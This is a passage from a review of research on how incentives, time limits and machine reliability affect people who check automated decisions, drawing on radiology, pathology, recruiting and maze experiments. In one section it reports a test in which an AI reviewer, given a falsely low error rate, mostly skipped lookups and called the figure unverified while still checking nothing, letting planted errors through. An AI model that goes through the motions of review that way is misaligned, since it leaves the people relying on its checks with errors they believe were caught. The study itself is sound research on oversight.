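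The firm can spend less on bonuses if people can tell where the software is likely to fail. Suppose that 1% of outputs are wrong but all the errors fall in a recognisable tenth of cases, where the error rate is therefore 10%. The firm can offer the $62.50 bonus on those cases alone, which averages about $6 per case over the whole queue. For this reason, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative advises choosing software that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier. In the example, halving the effort of a check from $5 to $2.50 would halve every bonus in the table.

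### When the worker gains and the institution loses

Workers who choose for themselves whether to use AI have a further option, which is to do the case by hand. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to delegate a case to AI and how much effort s to spend checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the case herself. The chance that a delegated case ends up right is

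p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

where p_a and p_w are the chances that the AI and the worker get a case right, and φ(s) is the chance that her checking detects an AI error. The worker and the institution both prefer right results, but in the main analysis the institution has more at stake and bears only part of the cost of her effort.

In the paper's illustrative example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Getting a case right rather than wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. A worker who finds it hard to spot AI errors, and who spends two units of effort on a case done by hand, gains 0.6 units by delegating without checking, because she saves the two units of effort and loses 1.4 from the lower accuracy. Her choice is rational and doesn't result from misjudging the AI. The institution loses 2.6 units from the extra errors and recovers only 0.6 from her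 reduced effort, so it is two units worse off.

Improving the AI system can cause this loss. If the AI had been right only 60% of the time, she would have lost 2.1 units in accuracy by delegating, so she would have kept working by hand. Raising the AI's accuracy from 60% to 65% therefore lowers the share of cases she gets right from 75% to 65%.

Huang and colleagues emphasise that tiny differences in checking ability can lead to sharply different behaviour. In the main model, this happens when workers switch from manual work to delegation with checking. A faster worker, for whom a manual case takes one unit, works by hand until her best checks would catch about 35% of AI errors, and then delegates every case with checking. Her accuracy slips from 75% to about 74%, so becoming slightly better at checking leaves the institution worse off until her checks catch about 38%.

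The change from checked to unchecked delegation is gradual. A worker whose ability is just above the threshold for checking does almost no checking, so a slightly weaker colleague checks only slightly less. This result depends on the first moments of checking being the most productive. If a reviewer has to spend two minutes opening and reading the file before she can find anything, a small loss of ability or a small rise in the reward for speed could make her stop checking altogether. Huang and colleagues find that the change can become less gradual when they relax assumptions like this one.

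The model also includes a limit on the worker's time. A tight limit can rule out both manual work and thorough checking, which pushes workers towards delegating and checking less. The three-minute plan would have this effect even on a reviewer who gets no bonus. Rewarding checks that the institution can observe has the opposite effect and narrows the range of abilities in which the institution loses. For example, the benefit office could log whether a reviewer opened the payslip, but not whether she read it.

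Huang and colleagues show how the model's quantities could be obtained from records, using data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on every condition in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI help, and took about a third less time with it. The AI alone matched them in 14. The pattern fits the model, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the authors present the exercise as an illustration rather than a test.

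### Over-trust, and a test on an AI reviewer

Reviewers can check too little even when their interests match the organisation's. Lijo models a reviewer who weighs all the consequences of an error, including those for other people, but may be wrong about how good the software is. As in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who knows the true error rate checks until the remaining risk falls to a threshold. The threshold is 0.85% if an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with once it escapes. If the software's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, she saves about 11.5 minutes a case, but no fewer errors escape. Fewer escape only when the software is so good that she stops checking.

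If a reviewer believes the software is ten times better than it is, her recorded time falls by about 12 minutes a case, as long as she still checks a little. Counting the extra errors, the total loss is 33.5 minutes. If she underestimates the software by the same factor, the loss is only about seven minutes. A throughput target rewards over-trust because it counts only the 12 minutes saved.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked briefs that each contained nine figures about three companies, and some had one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

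In 96% of 120 reviews where the instructions gave the true error rate, the AI reviewer either checked every line, using nine lookups, or checked none. When 2% of briefs were wrong, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of reviews, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. Lijo's formula predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate. Partial checks had some value, as a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors in a separate test, but the AI reviewer lost little by skipping partial checks.

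Lijo then told it that 3% of briefs were wrong when the true rate was 30%. It made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so wrong figures got through only because it hadn't looked up the lines that would have exposed them.

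Lijo states that the test is not direct evidence about people. The AI reviewer had its costs written into its instructions, so its behavior may show obedience more than a general tendency among checkers. It had no wage, no backlog of its own and no manager, and it couldn't get bored after 50 clean files. The experiment does show that over-trust can let errors through without boredom or fatigue, because a false error rate was enough. To find out whether people also switch between checking everything and checking nothing, an experimenter could give human reviewers different error rates and log which documents they open.

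## Experiments on time limits and the quality of judgement

Bartolucci and Vivo's rule and Lijo's search formula both assume that a reviewer with less time finds fewer errors. Experimenters can test this by giving people different amounts of time to judge similar cases and counting their mistakes.

### Less time, with no machine advice

Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies*, ran a small pilot test that measured how long five hospital radiologists each normally took to read a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at that pace and another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. At normal speed they made 6 major misses in 60 scans, or 10%. At double speed they made 16 in 60, or 27%, and four of the five did worse.

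Lijo's formula gives a similar result: halving the reading time should raise major misses from 10% to between 22% and 32% if between half and all of the scans contained a finding that a radiologist could miss. But five radiologists are too few to establish the shape of a curve. The reported p-value of 0.032 was also calculated as if the 120 readings were independent, although each radiologist supplied 24. In an interview about the study, Sokolovskaya herself asked for a larger one at several hospitals, with a mix of scans closer to an ordinary workload. Muroff and Berlin, whose review appears in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, object to drawing conclusions about all radiology practices from such small samples.

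*The PERFORM Study* found a bigger drop among trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology. They answered 73.2% of questions correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under time limits. However, the timed questions were harder. Adjusting for difficulty raises the timed score to 56.5%, so the harder questions account for about seven points of the 24-point drop.

The effect of a time limit on accuracy depends on how much time people had to begin with. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an experiment in which people who saw faces for a fifth of a second matched them correctly about 60% of the time, while those with two seconds did almost as well as those with no limit, at nearly 90%. In another experiment it cites, both novices and professional examiners did worse with two seconds than with 30. The first moments of looking seem to matter most, but how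 long extra time keeps helping varies by task.

### Advice before or after a first answer

People reviewing automated decisions can accept the machine's answer when time runs short. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) studied how this affects mistakes. Online participants chose medicines for sick aliens by working through a list of logical rules, with all the information they needed on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

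Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of flawed (inferior or wrong) recommendations that matched the participant's final answer. Participants under time pressure saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle. When the timer reached zero, it turned red and counted below zero, but participants could keep working.

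In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. In the smaller, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute shifts. Each cell of the table gives the result without timers, then with them, except in the last column, which gives only the over-reliance that Lijo's formula predicts with timers. The accuracy score gives half credit for an inferior medicine.

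| Experiment and type of advice | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Predicted over-reliance with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, no advice | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – | – |
| Larger, advice first | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% | 62% |
| Larger, own answer first | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% | 49% |
| Smaller, advice first | 48 → 39 | 74% → 72% | 51% → 56% | 58% |
| Smaller, own answer first | 65 → 56 | 75% → 75% | 37% → 42% | 42% |

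In the advice-first condition of the larger experiment, participants with timers earned roughly 65 points an hour instead of 36, and their accuracy was only three percentage points lower. But they also accepted more bad advice. About 40 of every 100 puzzles came with a flawed recommendation, and participants agreed with about 24 of those when timed, compared with 16 when not. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of review, because it can stay almost level while reviewers accept more of the machine's errors.

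When participants answered before seeing the advice, time limits increased over-reliance less, and the increase was not statistically significant. With timers running, these participants over-relied clearly less than people who saw the advice first. They also took about a third longer per puzzle. An office that asks reviewers to reach their own figure before they see the machine's should therefore expect this protection against over-reliance to make reviews take longer.

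Time pressure didn't necessarily make participants trust the AI more. Suppose people accept a flawed recommendation whenever they stop looking before they find the flaw. Lijo's formula then gives the share of flawed recommendations accepted after t seconds as e^(−t/κ), and the results without timers determine κ. When the advice came first in the larger experiment, κ was 85 seconds, so the formula predicts that participants would accept 62% of flawed recommendations at 41 seconds. They accepted 59%, and the other three predictions are also close.

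This is only a rough check. The observed rates have standard errors of four or five points, and the times are averages over all puzzles, including those where the AI was right. Some participants must also have reached the inferior medicine on their own, which the measure counts as over-reliance. Still, the fit suggests that hurried people accept more bad advice because they stop looking too early, which is also why hurried radiologists miss more tumours. To tell whether hurried people look less or trust the AI more, an experimenter has to record what they look at. One way is to make participants uncover each X-ray image bit by bit with the mouse, as Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) did in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*.

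In the smaller experiment, over-reliance did not rise significantly when advice came first, probably because the timed shifts changed how people worked in the untimed ones. Participants who had done a timed shift kept up much of the faster pace after the timers were removed. If reviewers at work do the same, they might not return to careful checking as soon as a throughput target is dropped, though a habit formed in five minutes may fade quickly.

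Participants who over-relied on the advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the more reliant half of participants scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The less reliant half did about as well either way and worked faster with the advice first. A benefit office could require only the reviewers who over-rely on automated decisions to work out their own figure first, but it would need to plant errors in some cases to identify those reviewers.

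### Ten seconds per tissue sample

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate shown. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

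Without AI, the average estimate was 13.6 percentage points off with no countdown and 15.3 points off with one. With AI, the average errors were smaller, at 11.7 and 12.2 points, and the difference between those two could easily be due to chance. The AI may therefore have reduced the effect of the countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues then looked at a threshold that matters for treatment. A sample needs about 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing to be reliable. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), an expert who had placed the sample on the correct side of the threshold when working alone moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Nineteen happened with the countdown and 19 without it. In another 29 cases, correct AI advice fixed a wrong judgement. The AI reduced the experts' average error, but when they crossed the threshold to agree with it, they were wrong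 more often than right.

The 7% figure is hard to apply elsewhere. It is a share of all estimates, including the many for which the AI was right, so people must have accepted a higher share of the wrong advice. However, people who judge the same image twice rarely give the same number, and some would have crossed the threshold without any advice. The experiment could not measure how many because it had no second unaided round.

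Time pressure may have made these reversals more serious. In the 38 cases, the average error was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues describe this difference but do not test it statistically, and it could be due to chance because each average comes from only 19 widely varying errors.

The evidence that the experts gave the AI more weight under pressure is stronger. Anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have already seen. If I is an expert's estimate when working alone, A the AI's estimate and F the expert's final answer, Rosbach and colleagues measure reliance as

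|F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|)

An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5, having moved halfway to the AI's estimate. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant change (p = 0.017). In a regression, the weight on the AI's estimate also rose with the countdown, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether the changes in these weights were larger than chance.

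Part of the increase may come from the formula used to measure reliance, which ignores the direction of a change. An expert who moved from 20% to 15%, away from the AI's 40%, would still score 0.17. If hurried estimates are less consistent, reliance appears to rise even when experts pay no more attention to the AI. Inconsistent first estimates can also shift weight towards the AI in the regression. The results therefore support stronger anchoring under time limits, but they probably overstate it somewhat.

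Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) warned in an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, that real deadlines in pathology come from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A single limit for a whole set of cases lets people move quickly through easy ones and save time for hard ones. Song, Zou and colleagues (2020) used such a limit in *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning*, giving 12 trainee pathologists 100 slides to check for stomach cancer, once with an hour for the whole set and once with no limit.

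The share of cancers caught by trainees reading digital slides without AI fell by 16 percentage points under the time limit. Results changed less among trainees who had AI help, but the groups were tiny. This AI also caught over 99% of cancers in a three-month hospital trial, so a trainee who relied on it in a hurry would rarely have missed one. Relying on a weaker system in the same way could have lowered the results.

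### Why time pressure doesn't always increase reliance

Older experiments on automated aids seem to disagree about the effect of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), by Rice and colleagues, as finding more dependence when time was short, and Rieger and Manzey (2020) as finding less. Rieger and Manzey had people search X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, with or without an aid.

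Some of the disagreement comes from treating reliance and performance as the same thing. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) varied both the time available and the reliability of the aid. People under time pressure relied on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. Rieger and Manzey's main conclusions are about performance, and people using the aid mostly did worse than it would have done alone. That can only happen if people overrule good advice more often than bad. In that setting, relying on the aid more would have improved their results.

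The effect of a time limit also depends on which stage of the decision it restricts. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately limited the time people had to form their own answer and the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects shown. People with more time to reconsider followed the AI more often. The effect of cutting the time for the first answer varied by task, and overall, people tended to keep their first answers.

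These results suggest that time pressure favours whichever answer is already in place. Accepting the machine's answer is the quickest way to finish when it comes first, but a person who has already given her own answer can finish sooner by keeping it than by working out why the machine disagrees. This would explain why timers clearly raised over-reliance in Swaroop and colleagues' larger experiment only when advice came first. It also fits the results for the pathologists, who saw the AI's estimate alongside each image two weeks after making their own estimates.

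Rieger and Manzey's experiments fit this explanation less well. When the advice came first, the shorter limit harmed accuracy about as much with the aid as without it, so people did not seem to use the aid to make up for lost time. When the advice came after their own inspection, the shorter limit harmed only those working without the aid, possibly because it cut the time for inspecting the image but left enough to consider the advice. If so, the result is consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that people need time to change their minds. It would also mean that having reviewers answer first gives less protection if the office then rushes them in comparing their answer with the advice, because they may ignore correct advice.

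The difficulty of the check could explain why the effects vary so much in size. Suppose an office cuts review from 20 minutes to three, and reviewers accept every error they don't find in the time allowed. If an error takes one minute to find on average, the share they accept rises from almost nothing to 5%. If it takes five minutes, the share rises from 2% to 55%. If it takes an hour, the share rises from 72% to 95%. A time limit does the most damage when it falls below the time that a typical check needs, and much less when checks are very easy or nearly impossible. A follow-up to Rice and colleagues' work also suggests that time pressure helps people make use of a reliable aid only when the target is hard to find, since people who can easily see the target have little need for an aid.

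Other results are consistent with an effect that depends on the task. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with more time anchored less on AI predictions. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment on consumers' price judgements that found no significant effect of time pressure on anchoring. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports more reliance under time pressure. *How Performance Pressure Influences* (2024) used time limits and pay to put pressure on people sorting genuine reviews from spam. The pressure improved their use of AI advice with some kinds of explanation and worsened it with others. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that hurried people defer to machines, but time limits probably do increase over-reliance when a reviewer sees the machine's answer first and needs longer than the limit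 to check it, as a caseworker with three minutes for a rent award does.

### Drafts written by language models

The machines in these experiments mostly gave a number, a category or a short recommendation. A language model can produce a whole letter or report, which a reviewer has to read before checking it. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed, a 600-word draft takes two and a half minutes to read. A reviewer with a three-minute target would then have 30 seconds to compare the draft with the file.

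People may also accept an answer more readily when it is written fluently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes this as plausible because confident language can make an answer seem more certain than it is, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested the idea directly.

In *The PERFORM Study*, language models answered 67.5% of the timed questions correctly, compared with 49.6% for the trainees. A hurried trainee who copied the models' answers would have scored higher on average but would also have repeated all their mistakes. The comparison suggests why someone short of time might accept a model's answer, but the models and trainees answered separately, so the study did not test whether trainees would do so.

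### Laboratory conditions and the working day

The experiments probably make people look more careful than they would be at work. Sessions were short, so nobody reviewed similar cases for months. Errors were also common. Swaroop and colleagues' AI gave flawed advice 40% of the time, and in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment about half of the AI's readings had substantial errors. Reviewers whose software is rarely wrong have less reason to keep checking for errors.

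Reviewers may not stay vigilant even when automated suggestions are often wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports results from the experiment with 27 radiologists that the EDPS cites. The experiment was not designed to study time pressure. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. Giving reviewers more time is unlikely to prevent such mistakes unless they use it to form their own view.

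Other features of these experiments could make people look less careful than they would be at work. Rosbach and colleagues' experts were unpaid volunteers who had no clinical history for the samples and knew that no patient depended on their estimates. Swaroop and colleagues paid participants $7 and offered a $3 bonus only to the best performer in each group. A caseworker may take more care because a family's rent is at stake. But she may also lose her job if she closes too few claims, and no participant faced a comparable risk.

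The experiments differ from claim review most in the work itself. Most of the limits were only seconds long, and people could generally find everything they needed on the screen. Someone who estimates tumour cells in ten seconds looks at the same image as someone with no limit, only for less time. A reviewer held to three minutes per rent claim will probably skip whole steps, such as calling the employer to ask whether the £300 was a one-off payment, which the reviewer can't learn by studying the payslip more closely.

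## Experiments on pay, machine reliability and reviewers' effort

Reviewers with plenty of time still have to decide whether to use it. The models of their incentives predict that they check less when the machine is more reliable, when checking is harder and when catching an error earns them less. Experimenters have tested each prediction, though the one about reliability has the least evidence behind it.

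### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the effect of AI reliability on 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter looked at 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others saw AI recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or over 99% of the time, and knew which of the three they had. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

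The table covers the 32 applications that followed a practice round and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The last column combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, so a confident mistake counts more heavily than a hesitant one.

| Accuracy of the AI | Followed the AI | Seconds per application | Right decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
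| No AI | – | 20 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a statistically significant difference. This is what the incentive models predict. However, recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have increased effort, rather than the better one reducing it. Effort also did not fall further when the AI was almost always right, although the expected gain from checking was then at least 15 times smaller. Nineteen seconds may be close to the minimum time needed to open and read an application. Recruiters had plenty of time, since 44 applications at 20 seconds each take about 15 minutes and they were paid for an hour.

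The paper's best-known claim is that recruiters with the better AI made less accurate judgements. When decisions were scored only as right or wrong, the two groups differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The claim depends on the confidence-weighted score, for which p was 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the statistical controls. Ethan Mollick goes further in his book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, saying that recruiters with high-quality AI decided worse than those with none, but the table shows that they did slightly better.

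The finding that recruiters followed the 75% AI on 53% of applications is also puzzling, given that they were right on 75.4%. For both figures to hold, they must have accepted only about 5% of the AI's wrong recommendations while rejecting 31% of its right ones. People who got 28% of applications wrong by themselves could hardly have been that good at spotting the AI's errors. Even recruiters who ignored the AI would have agreed with it about 61% of the time, if their errors were unrelated to its errors. The paper may have measured "following" in some way other than simple agreement, so the 53% needs checking against the original data.

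Collins points out that the AI that was 85% accurate would have done much better without the recruiters, who brought its accuracy down to 74%, so in that sense they relied on it too little. Doctors made the same mistake in a trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Dell'Acqua's own theoretical model rules out relying too little on the AI because it assumes that anyone who makes the effort gets the right answer. Under that assumption, even a useless AI leads to perfect decisions, because everybody checks. But the recruiters were right only 72% of the time when they worked alone, so extra effort did not guarantee a better decision.

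Collins also doubts that the accuracy figures caused the difference in behaviour. The instructions said that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, whereas the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have responded to the praise rather than the numbers. To settle this, someone would have to repeat the experiment with the same wording for both systems. The paper was still unpublished when Collins wrote in December 2024, and HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* cites it as a 2022 working paper.

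### Easier checks and costlier mistakes

There is stronger evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked online participants which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could find the error by following the route.

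Without the highlighted route, participants accepted more wrong suggestions in a medium maze of 25 by 25 squares than in an easy one of 10 by 10. Highlighting made no clear difference in either maze, but it reduced over-reliance in a hard maze of 50 by 50. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to how much effort the highlighting saves. A small maze is already easy to solve, so highlighting saves little effort, but in a large maze, following the highlighted route is far easier than finding the way out.

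Other participants received the same route in words, as a long list of lefts, rights, ups and downs. They over-relied more than people with the highlighted route and about as much as people with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, which made the mistake obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

In a fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Each correct answer earned them one cent in half of the session and 50 cents in the other half. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. Highlighting the route had a larger effect than multiplying the bonus by 50. The reductions were 2.47 and 0.93 on the paper's statistical scale, and their ranges of uncertainty did not overlap. An office that has money for either better displays or bigger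 bonuses therefore has a reason to try the displays first.

Both results fit the earlier condition for when a reviewer checks. Highlighting raises κ, the rate at which she finds errors, and the bonus raises v, what catching one is worth to her. But few office errors are as visible as a line through a wall. If a reviewer can't tell from the screen whether the £300 will recur, highlighting it may make a wrong award look well supported.

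### Bonuses for working without the machine

An employer could also pay people to reach their own answers. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and IBM, start from the reason people might not do so. Suppose a person earns γ for a right answer and loses β for a wrong one, and that solving the case herself costs her effort worth λ. She does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever

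P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right. If a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is worth 1.5p, she should accept an AI that is up to 25 percentage points less accurate than she is. A bonus of λ/P_H for each case she solves correctly by herself removes this bias. At 75% accuracy, that would be 2p.

To test such bonuses, Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or moved to another screen to choose a category themselves. Sixty people worked under each of three pay schemes:

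- Flat pay gave 6p for every right answer.
- The uniform bonus gave 3p for every right answer, plus 3p if the participant had chosen to solve the image herself.
- The targeted bonus gave 3p for every right answer, plus 6p for solving an image correctly when the AI's confidence was low.

The maximum payout was the same in all three. The study's closest measure of accepting wrong advice is how often people accepted the AI on images where people usually outperform it.

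| Result | Flat pay | Uniform bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accepted the AI where people do better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Accepted the AI where the AI does better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Right where people do better | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Right overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made participants less likely to accept the AI's advice on images where people do better, but they reduced acceptance much more on images where the AI does better. Under the uniform bonus, participants chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer in 45% of cases, compared with 17% under flat pay. Some will have reached that answer by solving the image, but others told the researchers that they had chosen to solve it to collect the bonus. Participants accepted less of the AI's advice where people do better, but their accuracy there did not improve.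 If a benefit office paid reviewers for entering their own figure, they could similarly copy the machine's figure and enter it as their own.

The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is weak, even though its results look better. Holstein and colleagues report an overall gain of only 0.09 standard deviations as highly significant, with a t-statistic of 5.04. With 60 people in each group, a gain of that size gives a t-statistic of about 0.5, which is well within chance. The weighted test they used probably counted the weights as extra participants. By the same calculation, the seven-point gain on images where people do better could also be due to chance. The effect of the uniform bonus on copying is far larger and isn't affected by this problem.

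Participants with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported a greater mental load. Multiplying the number of images they completed by their accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 under flat pay. A manager with a throughput target would probably consider the targeted bonus a failure, even if it made each answer slightly more reliable.

### Reviewers who change the wrong answers

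Effort helps only if reviewers can tell which answers need changing. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how American school students had ranked in a mathematics test. Participants chose to take recommendations from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other could adjust it first.

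Participants chose the model over the human adviser 73% of the time when they could change its answer and 66% when they couldn't. Those who could change it also felt more confident in the predictions they submitted, but their average error was slightly higher, at 18.0 percentile points compared with 17.4 (p = 0.04). Both groups received almost identical recommendations, so the adjustments probably caused the increase.

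These reviewers changed 63% of the recommendations, even though the system had already filled in the answer and they could have submitted it with no effort. But they did not focus their changes on the worst recommendations. They changed 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 points, compared with 64% of the rest, and their corrections to the worst quarter were smaller.

Lack of information explains this better than lack of motivation. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, such as family background and favourite subject. The model's largest errors probably concerned students who had done much better or worse than those facts suggested, and nothing on the screen identified these students. Sele and Chugunova paid up to 15 Swiss francs for accuracy, but a larger reward would not have given participants the missing information. A caseworker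 who can ring an employer for more information is better placed to spot such errors, if she has time to call.

Officials handling real cases can behave very differently from these participants. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people who use RisCanvi, a Catalan system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time. They too start from the machine's answer, with one button to confirm it and another to change it, so starting from that answer doesn't by itself determine how often people intervene. An official who overrides the system may have to defend the decision if the prisoner reoffends, but a participant doesn't have to justify moving a student's predicted rank by ten points.

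### Experts who miss errors without a target

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions and no throughput target. Even the most experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so removing a target does not guarantee careful review. The size of the harm is less clear because, as Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers did not compare these results with readings made without AI, and so could not say how many of the same mammograms the radiologists would have judged correctly alone.

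Skill matters too, since the inexperienced readers did even worse, but neither experience nor training fully protects reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors who had been trained in how AI works.

Eye-tracking can help to show whether a radiologist who missed a tumour overlooked it or saw something suspicious and deferred to the machine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers looked at these cases for less time and were less likely to fix their eyes on the cancer. This points to inattention rather than deference, at least for some of the missed tumours. The eye-tracking data don't show why readers looked less. They may have trusted the AI,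 or decided that more searching wasn't worth the effort.

### How far incentives explain the results

Money and effort influence checking. In each maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues changed the bonus or the difficulty of the check while keeping the AI equally accurate, and over-reliance generally moved in the predicted direction. The copying in Holstein and colleagues' experiment is also a response to pay. It is what one would expect from Holmström and Milgrom's argument when an employer rewards a visible action instead of careful thought.

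The prediction that effort falls as machines improve has much less support. Of these experiments, only Dell'Acqua's varied the machine's reliability, and effort fell at just one of the two steps. The contracting paradox, in which the bonus needed to keep people checking grows as errors become rarer, is therefore still mostly theoretical for human reviewers.

Trust is difficult to separate from incentives because a more reliable machine gives people both good reason to trust it and less reason to check it. An experiment could separate them by keeping the machine's true error rate and its description fixed and changing only what reviewers earn for catching an error. If reviewers still missed errors when the reward was high and the check was easy, misplaced trust or inattention would be the more likely cause. The maze experiment with different bonuses is close to this design, but its AI was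 wrong in one maze out of four. When errors are rarer, a reviewer who has approved 200 correct awards in a row may stop looking closely even if the next error would earn her a large bonus.

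## Field data on time per case and the quality of decisions

Patent examiners, smear screeners and auditors judge similar cases for years under time limits set by others, so records of their work can show whether people working under tight limits find ways to keep up their standards. Smear screeners are the most similar to the benefit office's reviewers, because since 2003 machines have chosen which parts of a slide the screeners look at first, while patent examiners and auditors do the whole task themselves.

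### Patent examiners who lose hours on promotion

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications, and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. This takes 19 hours on average, including exchanges with the applicant's lawyer. The office enforces the pace with a quota. Examiners earn up to two credits per application, and managers check every two weeks whether they have met the quota. The hours allowed depend on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10% to 15%.

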